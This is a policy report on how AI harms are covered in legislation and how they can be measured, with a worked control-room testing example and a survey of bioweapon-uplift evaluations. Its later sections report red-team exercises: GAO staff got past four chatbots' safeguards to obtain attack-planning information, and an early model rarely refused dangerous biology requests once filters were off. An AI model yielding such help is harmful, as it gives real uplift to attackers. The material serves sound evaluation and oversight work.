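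These probabilities deserve less weight than the rough ordering. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Because $100 billion is only about a third of one per cent of annual US output, an economic harm could reach that threshold far more easily than an attack could kill a million people. Saeri and colleagues point out that raters may find security disasters easier to picture than gradual economic change, which could bias the probabilities in the other direction. The participants were specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

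### Limits of the document count

The 684 documents come from AGORA, an archive run by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at CSET. AGORA leaves out laws that apply to AI but were not written for it, including securities regulation, civil rights law and the law of negligence. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* gives the example of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the archive excludes, though it would include federal guidance on how the Act applies to discriminatory AI. General labour law is missing for the same reason. A harm that older law already handles well can therefore look neglected in the archive.

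The count also gives a bill that died in committee the same weight as a statute. In the wider archive, which includes states and other countries, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that 43% of the documents it classed as "hard law" had passed, 46% were defunct and the rest were pending. AGORA also splits large acts into separate documents, one for each AI provision. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, 111 of the 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025 came from the annual defence authorisation acts. Splitting these acts makes the count for national security larger than it would be if each act counted once.

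The scoring may also contain errors. According to CSET, the researchers chose the language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to count a risk as covered when a document merely uses the language of governance. In its earlier *AI Governance Map*, the Initiative discarded the result for "governance failure" because the model had misinterpreted the term. Hung and colleagues use a scoring rule meant to prevent this, but their count of 267 documents for that risk should still be treated with caution.

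The counts in two rows of the table above may be swapped. The study's appendix prints the definition of cyberattacks and weapons beside the label for fraud, and vice versa. The counts are unaffected if this is only a printing mistake, but if the model used the swapped definitions, 160 documents mention cyberattacks or weapons and 112 mention fraud.

Human coders at the Emerging Technology Observatory read the 147 enacted documents separately, which provides a partial check. Security was again the most common risk, and the most common harms were to health or safety, rights or liberties, and infrastructure. Provisions on rights are more common than the debate over social harms might suggest, but some of these provisions concern criminals who exploit soldiers' personal accounts, a very different problem from biased hiring tools.

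### Why economic harms get so little detail

One explanation is that these harms are hard to measure. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside evaluators. It covered only effects that evaluators can examine before a model is in use, such as bias, privacy and energy consumption. It excluded inequality and effects on employment because they depend on what people do with a model. A legislator who wants to require a test for job losses has no standard one to cite.

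Difficulty of measurement can't fully explain how much attention each harm gets. A data centre's electricity use is easy to meter, but only two federal documents treat environmental harm in detail. The risk that a model will help someone build a weapon gets some of the most detailed coverage, even though it is very hard to estimate.

Existing law may make new documents unnecessary. This explanation is plausible for finance and health care, which already have extensive rules, and Hung and colleagues give it as a reason for caution about their results. It fits discrimination less well, because federal authors have written 37 detailed documents on discriminatory AI even though civil rights law already exists. It is weaker still for job losses, because American labour law deals with pay, safety and notice of mass layoffs but generally leaves employers free to replace staff with software.

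Party politics probably matters as well. Hung and colleagues note that questions about who gains and who loses are hard to agree on, and the White House's instruction to remove diversity and climate change from NIST's framework shows how quickly such subjects become partisan. But deadlock alone would not explain why so few of the 684 documents mention inequality, because they include bills that never passed, and a member of Congress can introduce a bill without votes from the other party. Members may not bother to draft bills they expect to fail.

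The remaining explanation is institutional. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored prominent AI frameworks and found that coverage is concentrated on risks that existing institutions can already handle. Economic and systemic risks had the lowest average score, 0.30, compared with 0.73 for security and conflict. In the United States, the Department of Labor and two federal antitrust authorities have some responsibility for economic harms, but they are not tasked with testing AI models and have no regular occasion for new law. Labour policy has no equivalent of the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes every year and to which members attach AI provisions.

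This last explanation best accounts for security's lead in enacted law, and the lack of an accepted test is a good reason for the missing detail on jobs. Counting documents can't show how much each explanation contributes. The difference matters to a government that wants to change the pattern, because a better measure of job losses would achieve little if no agency were required to use it.

### The dispute over a narrow security remit

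Some governments deliberately leave social harms out of their testing. Britain's AISI dropped bias from its scope in February 2025, and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, defended the decision in a letter to a parliamentary committee (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). He wrote that others were dealing with bias and freedom of speech, and that the public expected an institute of this kind to focus on serious security risks. In a written statement the same day, he said that the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). Making such decisions would draw the institute into political arguments that have little to do with security risks such as chemical weapons.

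In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the AI Safety Institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, as The Independent recalled. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, later said that its focus had been on security "from the start" (UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*), which is hard to reconcile with that original brief.

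LBC reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Safety Institute's scope. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing". UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reported that the charity objected to the move away from bias and transparency towards crime and national security.

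Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone else can do the work. In his statement, Kyle mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government grant competition for ways to tackle bias in AI, but such competitions do not routinely test commercial models. Reuel and colleagues, however, found that outside evaluators already examine bias more broadly and rigorously than developers do. Anyone with access to a released chatbot can compare its answers about different ethnic groups, while testing whether it helps with nerve agents may require classified knowledge and a secure laboratory. This is a good argument for letting a small specialist institute concentrate on weapons.

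This argument is weaker when the developer holds the evidence. Only developers can report with authority where their training data came from or how they treat the workers who label it. Developers interviewed by Reuel and colleagues gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or a rule required them. Another body could take over this work from a security institute, but it would need the power to demand the information.

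Most evidence on jobs comes from employers and national statistics. Saeri and colleagues argue that concentrated power and inequality arise largely from the structure of markets, so they should be handled through competition policy and labour protection rather than by developers' safety teams. A country could therefore limit its testing institute to a few harms and still have a broad risk framework, as long as it made named agencies responsible for the economic harms and gave them a budget and a deadline. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, instead assigns weapons, civil liberties and labour markets to the Department of Energy.

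## Turning a harm category into something measurable

Clause (C) of S. 2938 would have the Department of Energy estimate how likely a given model is to cause "a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure". The phrase leaves open which infrastructure counts, how much disruption amounts to a threat and over what period. An evaluator can get from these words to a usable test in seven steps:

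1. define the harm in words that could prove false;
2. trace the causal chain from the model to the harm;
3. choose the level at which to measure;
4. choose indicators;
5. fix the baseline;
6. fix the threshold before testing;
7. state what result would change the decision.

Recent official guidance follows a similar order. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on "test, evaluation, verification and validation" (TEVV), starts from an organisation's objectives. The framework has four stages, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights: articulate and organise; define and construct; apply and measure; and synthesise and interrogate.

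A hypothetical case with invented figures illustrates the steps. A regional electricity company wants to give its control-room staff an AI assistant that recommends which circuits to switch on or off during a storm. A regulator has to decide whether to allow it.

### Defining the harm and tracing its causes

"The assistant threatens the power grid" is not a useful definition because no observation could show it to be false. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) address this problem with a framework from political science. They separate the *background concept*, everything people might mean by a term, from the *systematized concept*, an explicit definition tied to things someone can observe. After defining the concept, evaluators build *measurement instruments*, such as scoring rules, and use them to produce *measurements*.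 People who can't read the scoring code can still debate the definition. For example, a hospital manager could object that it ignores short power cuts.

The regulator could define the harm as an event, such as the assistant causing at least one outage in its first year that cuts off more than 50,000 customers for over four hours. Or it could define a hazard, such as operators who use the assistant causing an outage of that size in more than 1 in 1,000 simulated storms. The first definition is closer to what customers care about, and the company already keeps outage records. The second is better for deciding whether to approve the assistant, because it gives a result before anyone is at risk and fits the bill's word "threat". The regulator can later use the outage records to check how well the simulation predicted real outages.

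Both definitions cover only reliability. Safety needs a separate definition because safety and reliability can conflict. For example, shutting off a fallen power line protects passers-by but leaves customers without electricity.

The next step is to work out how the assistant could lead to an outage. An operator might follow bad advice, or an attacker might use the assistant to get into the control system. An attacker could do more damage and would choose the worst moment, which is a reason to start there. Bad advice needs no enemy and could come on any working day. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue that evaluators have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The regulator therefore needs both chains, but they call for different tests. The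 chain for bad advice is:

P(outage) = P(bad advice) × P(operator follows it) × P(protective equipment fails to prevent the outage)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the assistant gives dangerous advice in 2% of storms, operators follow it 30% of the time, and the equipment then fails to prevent an outage 5% of the time, the result is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0003, or 3 outages in 10,000 storms. Requiring a second operator to confirm each switch might halve the 30% figure, which would reduce outages as much as halving the rate of dangerous advice.

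### Choosing the level, the indicator and the baseline

The division into model, system and society levels closely resembles an earlier scheme from Google DeepMind. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. They collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023 and found few that addressed human interaction or systemic impact.

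Later work has focused on that gap. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, a system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. *CIRCLE* (2026) proposes structured tests for second-order effects such as changes in who makes decisions and whether staff keep their skills. Skill loss matters in a control room, where an operator who has relied on an AI assistant for two years may cope badly with a storm on the day the assistant breaks down. A one-day simulation would not reveal this.

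At the model level, the regulator could give the assistant data from past storms and have engineers grade its advice. This test is cheap, and the company could repeat it after every update. At the system level, operators would work through storms in a simulator using the assistant. This test costs far more, but it is the only one of the two that shows how often operators follow bad advice. The regulator could run the model test first and use the simulator only if the advice is mostly sound.

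As an indicator, the evaluation could use the number of recommendations that engineers rate as unsafe, or the customer-hours of power lost in the simulator. Counting unsafe recommendations provides more data because it includes those that happened to do no damage. Customer-hours reflect severity, since a village without power for an hour counts for less than a city without power for a day.

Customer-hours are also easier for software to count, but that may not be an advantage. In the control room, a count of lost customer-hours would miss cases where the operator spotted a dangerous recommendation just in time. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score, and advises them to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance comes from the International Network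 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU.

The baseline could come from a control group of operators who face the same simulated storms without the assistant, or from the company's outage record over the past five years. The record reflects the effects of tired crews and faulty equipment, which a simulator may leave out. But the weather and the network change from year to year, so the control group better isolates the assistant's effect. The control group should keep all its current software and manuals, or the comparison will make the assistant look better than it is.

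### Fixing the threshold and the decision

The regulator should publish its threshold before anyone sees the results, because someone who has seen them can pick a threshold that the product meets. A relative threshold might require that operators with the assistant lose no more customer-hours than the control group, which avoids deciding how many outages are acceptable. An absolute threshold, such as at most 1 large outage in 1,000 storms, does require that decision, but it prevents the regulator from approving an assistant merely because existing practice is as bad. The regulator could require the company to meet both. National thresholds are much harder to set because they have to cover harms that can't be measured in the same unit.

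The last step is to write down what the regulator will do after each possible result. If it would approve the assistant whatever the simulator showed, it shouldn't pay for the test. The regulator also needs a rule for unclear results. It could refuse approval until the company produces more evidence, which protects customers and gives the company a reason to pay for a larger test. Refusal makes more sense where a mistake could cut off a hospital. Where staff can reverse a mistake within minutes, it makes more sense to allow limited use, perhaps only in calm weather and with a second operator confirming each switch. Limited use would produce evidence from real operations, at some risk to customers.

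### Reliable tests of the wrong thing

A test is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If the regulator gives the assistant the written exam that human operators take, and the assistant scores 96% every time, the exam is reliable. But it may not be a valid test of whether the assistant would cause outages, because it tests knowledge of the rules, while handling a storm requires judgement from incomplete readings.

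Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence about validity. The control-room test might use them like this:

| Kind of validity | Question | Evidence in the control-room case |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable? | Experienced operators find the simulated storms realistic |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the concept and nothing else? | The storms include floods and equipment faults as well as wind |
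| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | Engineers who review the sessions independently reach similar ratings |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | Ratings do not simply follow how fluently the assistant writes |
| Hypothesis | Does it reproduce what is already known? | Results get worse when sensor readings are missing |
| Predictive | Does it predict related events outside the test? | Control rooms with poor results later report more switching errors |
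| Consequential | What happens because people use the test? | Operators do not start trusting any assistant that has passed |

Problems with content validity often emerge only when outsiders review the definition. Wallach and colleagues discuss a measure of text that demeans social groups, which counts patterns such as comparing people to animals. A colleague might notice that it omits common slurs, and disabled people might point out that it omits calling them "inspirational". Discriminant validity can also fail. Some scores on mathematical reasoning correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should be unrelated to reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests checking groups of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) together. Scores on different mathematics benchmarks should correlate with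 each other, and more strongly than they correlate with scores for other abilities.

Most published benchmarks offer little evidence of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. One of the paper's examples is a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle. A model's score on that exam would not predict how the model copes with larger numbers.

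*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) argues that the evidence needed to validate a test depends on how far the claim goes beyond what the test measures. An exam score needs little supporting evidence to show that the assistant knows the rules, but much more to show that it won't cause a citywide blackout.

### How much a clean result proves

Even a valid test covers only a limited number of cases. Suppose operators work through 300 simulated storms with the assistant and cause no large outage. If the true rate of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

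(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model passes every one of n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 trials the limit is about 1%, so a chatbot that passed 300 safety tests without a failure could still fail 1% of the time. At a million uses a day, that would mean 10,000 daily failures. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

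The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If the 300 storms are variations on 10 real ones, and the assistant handles each set of variations in the same way, there are in effect only 10 trials, and the limit is about 26%. Testing only on wind storms, however many, would not show how the assistant handles a flood.

The regulator's threshold was 1 large outage in 1,000 storms, so it would need about 3,000 simulator sessions without a large outage, which few companies could staff. It can instead measure each step in the causal chain separately. Thousands of runs of the model alone would show how often it gives dangerous advice. A few hundred simulator sessions with deliberately planted dangerous advice would show how often operators follow it, and engineering records would supply the failure rate of the protective equipment. The regulator can then multiply these rates to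 estimate the risk of an outage. But if the model is more likely to give dangerous advice in storms that also damage the equipment, the regulator has to use the equipment's failure rate for those storms, or it will underestimate the risk.

Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the particular questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of those questions. Using results from 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST shows that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized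 accuracy. A regulator nearly always wants the generalized figure, because the model will face cases that were not in the test.

A month earlier, NIST had asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft voluntary guidance on defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST says that such tests can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short. That makes them a sensible first screen for a testing programme with 270 days to report, but they leave out the operator.

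### NIST's tests with people

NIST has also tried to measure what happens when people use AI products, in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing. In *model testing*, evaluators give an application a fixed set of prompts to confirm what it can do. In *red teaming*, people try to make it break its rules. In *field testing*, people use it as they normally might.

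Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Testers used them in three harmless scenarios, each a stand-in for something more serious:

- *TV Spoilers*: the application discusses a television series without giving away the plot, which stands in for protecting private or dangerous information.
- *Meal Planner*: it suggests food that fits a person's diet, which stands in for risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias.
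- *Pathfinder*: it helps to plan a trip, which stands in for the risk that a model confidently states falsehoods.

Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, and human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined these into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST (2025) gives three examples:

| Testing level | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
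|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. But even within a column, the scores differ between levels of testing. Model testing gave Application C its worst score and the other two their best, so a buyer who saw only those results would have misjudged how all three did with ordinary users. The model tests were also very small. NIST lists only eight prompts for the meal planner, including one asking for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

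In these examples, the overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores. Averaging them would lower Application C's score from 6.30 to about 4.2. Taking the highest is cautious, but it lets eight unusual prompts outweigh all the field results.

The annotators also had trouble agreeing on what counted as a failure. When NIST asked whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times. Violations made up 29% of the clear answers, compared with 18% in a smaller set of calibrated judgements. If trained annotators struggle to judge violations involving plot spoilers and recipes, they will find it far harder to judge "a significant erosion of civil liberties".

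The pilot followed the seven steps except that NIST decided which questions counted towards the score only after testing, though it says future rounds could do this at the design stage. The stand-ins also need evidence that they predict performance on the real risks. Developers train their models much harder to withhold weapons information than television spoilers, so an application that reveals spoilers might still withhold dangerous information. ARIA is useful mainly because it shows that testing with people is feasible and can change the results. NIST has said the programme might later examine effects on the workforce, if resources allow.

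### Which social impacts developers and outsiders test

Outside such programmes, most evidence on social impact comes from developers' own reports and from independent researchers. Reuel and colleagues scored reports from both on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A report got 0 if it contained no evaluation of a subject and 3 if it described an evaluation in enough detail for readers to understand it. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and those from independent researchers averaged 2.64.

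The gap is real, but the method probably makes it look larger than it is. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, but they included developers' reports even if those contained none. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, so a flawed test could still get a 3 if the report described it fully.

Developers and outsiders both gave the most consistent attention to sensitive content and the least attention to labour conditions. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned labour conditions, and outsiders produced almost nothing about them. Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Reporting on bias also declined, but it recovered among the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025.

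Ten interviews with people from organisations that develop models help explain this pattern. One said that companies worry about toxic output because it threatens their reputation, and that bias is less closely tied to that risk. Another said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". A third called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing about it to avoid looking bad. Ten interviews are too few to represent the industry. But developers did report environmental impacts in earlier years, so they can't have stopped mainly because the impacts are hard to measure.

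### Whether a model test can say anything about diffuse harm

Reva Schwartz, the first-named author of ARIA's 2024 plan, and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot account for how people use AI, how they act on its output, or how this affects society. On this view, testing a model is the wrong way to find out whether it will weaken the labour market, because the answer depends mostly on things outside the model. They would instead use field tests and *programme evaluation*, which is the set of methods governments use to judge whether a policy such as a training scheme has worked.

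No model test can measure the size of a diffuse harm, but a test can show whether one step towards that harm is possible. Suppose officials fear that insurers will replace claims clerks with a particular model. For the harm to occur, the model has to handle claims well enough, insurers have to buy it and cut posts rather than take on more business, and the clerks have to fail to find comparable work. If a test shows that the model gets a quarter of claims wrong, the first step is unlikely and officials can worry less about this route for now. If the model handles claims well, they have a reason to pay for a survey of insurers.

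Ruling a step out is harder than ruling it in, because a model that fails a capability test may still have the ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to draw out a model's best performance before they conclude otherwise. That conclusion holds only until a better model arrives. Even before then, the harm could occur without the first step if an insurer dismissed its clerks because it expected the model to improve.

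Evaluators also have to know whether a higher capability score means more or less risk, which can differ between causal chains even for the same score. In the insurance case, a more accurate model makes the harm more likely. In the control room, more accurate advice makes an outage through operator error less likely, though the same skill with electrical networks might help an attacker.

Some harms depend little on what the model can do. For example, whether a market has too few AI suppliers depends mostly on ownership, contracts and access to chips. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) advises developers to keep tracking important risks that they cannot yet measure. A government could do the same by listing such harms in its reports as "not tested", so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a pass.

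## Testing whether a model helps an adversary

Clause (B) of S. 2938 covers weaponisation by foreign states, terrorist organisations and other adversaries. An evaluator has to decide which adversary to test for, because a model that helps a novice may add little to a state weapons programme. Most public tests use novices, who are easier to recruit than experts, so these tests provide little evidence of how much a model would help a hostile state.

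Evaluators mainly use three kinds of test. They can ask the model knowledge questions, have experts red-team it, or run a controlled uplift trial that compares people who have the model with people who do not. Each is usually slower and more expensive than the one before, but closer to a real attack.

### Knowledge questions

In a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, evaluators give the model questions that normally require a specialist and compare its score with specialists' scores. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems in virology experiments. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better on it than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574 against an expert baseline of 0.221, according to *Section 2* of online notes on the model's system card (the safety report a developer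 publishes with a model).

Such benchmarks are most useful when models score poorly. An organiser of a large laboratory trial explained in a post for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, that companies could once cite scores below expert level to help rule out risk. But models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, and a high score shows only that lack of knowledge would not stop a model from helping an adversary.

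The newest government-backed benchmark, DualChem, covers chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released it in October 2026 as the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI, the federal testing centre at NIST. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. All of them are *dual-use*, meaning that the answer could serve a good or a harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered around 50% of the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly.

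DualChem also examines whether models refuse more often when a question carries high risk and little benefit. Scale's researchers expected them to, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use.

Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a model. Accuracy on 600 questions can't measure uplift without a baseline and evidence that novices can use the correct answers.

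Knowledge questions can be expensive to write. METR's post puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Once written, a benchmark can be rerun cheaply on every new model, but that advantage shrinks if models overtake the experts within months.

### Expert red teaming

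In expert red teaming, specialists question a model at length, follow up on vague answers and judge how much it would help an attacker. This can expose weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss. For example, a model might list every step of a procedure without flagging that the overall plan is impractical.

In 2026, Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos Preview with red teaming, automated tests and uplift trials. According to the notes on *Claude Mythos Preview*, experts gave its uplift a median rating of 2 out of 4, and none gave it the top rating. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, and it concluded that the model had probably crossed the lower one, which covers help with known weapons. The model had not crossed the higher one, partly because it lacked original scientific reasoning and judged feasibility poorly.

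These ratings are informed opinions about what would happen if someone else used the model. An expert may overrate the danger by silently correcting the model's mistakes, which a novice would follow. The expert may also underrate it by forgetting how much a beginner gains from a thorough explanation.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran a covert version of this exercise in spring 2026 and published the results in November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes tests of the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In less than 12 hours, each chatbot produced feasible information for planning an attack, two for attacks meant to kill many people and two for attacks on the electricity grid. The chatbots' safeguards responded every time, for instance by refusing or suspending an account, but GAO's staff got past them. The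 staff then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

One success per product is enough to show that its safeguards can fail, but not how often they fail or which of the four products is safest. GAO also says that the information was not new and that the chatbots helped by assembling it in hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, the uplift is the time saved, which a test of success rates could miss. But GAO had no comparison group working on the same plans without a chatbot, so the size of the saving is an estimate.

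Outside testers can work fast enough to change a product before its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and reported preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct jump in biological capability. But when OpenAI switched off the product's separate biological filters, an early version of the model rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a backup safeguard.

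### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures what novices could do with a model's help, rather than relying on opinions. Researchers recruit people who resemble the adversary and randomly assign them to use either the model or ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Both groups attempt the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, with the same time and equipment. Graders then score the work without knowing which group produced it.

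Without random assignment, more capable or confident people might choose to use the model and do better for that reason. Blind scoring keeps graders who expect the model to help from marking its users' work generously. However, participants usually know which group they are in, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot, and those without the model may try less hard.

Uplift can also be negative, if a model misleads people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

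How many people a trial needs depends mainly on the size of the effect that the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed with ordinary tools and a government wants to know if a model raises this to 25%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% *power*. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the standard approximation is:

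people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80% power. The expression in square brackets measures how much results vary by chance. With 10% and 25%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225 = 96.7, so the trial needs 97 people in each group. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, detecting smaller effects takes many more people. A rise from 10% to 17.5%, half as large, would need about 327 people per group.

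The same approximation gives the chance that a trial of a given size would detect the rise from 10% to 25%:

| People per group | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15% |
| 25 | 30% |
| 50 | 52% |
| 97 | 80% |
| 200 | 98% |

A trial with 10 people per group would therefore miss this rise about six times in seven. If the researchers then report "no significant difference", a regulator learns almost nothing about whether the model is safe. Small trials that do find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it, because only an unusually large difference can pass the statistical test. Graders can get more information from a small group by giving partial credit instead of recording only pass or fail, but then someone has to decide how many points represent a real danger.

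### What the biology trials have found

The early trials found little evidence that models help an adversary. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which access to GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet in planning biological threats. In a red-team exercise by the research organisation RAND, attack plans written with and without a model did not differ significantly in viability. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

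Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers to have reported a trial of this kind by July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The trials showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. A small trial is a better reason to add safeguards than to forgo them, because unneeded safeguards do much less harm than a successful attack.

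Two larger studies from February 2026 appear to contradict each other. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested novices at a computer on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without models on three of the four sets for which the study had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

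The evidence is weaker than the precise figure of "4.16 times" suggests. Ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical training typically did one coding task each. A few participants found questions from two public benchmarks online. In many cases the models alone scored higher than the novices using them, so better-trained users might have gained more.

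In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models, with the models' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants got safety training but no scientific instruction. They worked on stand-ins for the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Staff shuffled the two groups' samples together before scoring them.

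Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. On growing cells alone, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, which narrowly missed statistical significance. That difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but leaving out the others weakens the protection random assignment gives against bias. The model group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

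The trial had too few successes to establish whether the model helped. Its designers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and calculated that they needed about 75 people in each. The work proved much harder than they expected. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the formula above, detecting a doubling of the success rate itself, to 13.2%, would take about 318 people per group.

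The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the core tasks excludes anything above a 2.6-fold increase in the success rate, to about 17%. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold increase on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

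One explanation for the gap between results on the computer and in the laboratory is *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If this explanation is right, better models would not help novices much until the models could demonstrate a technique or watch someone attempt it.

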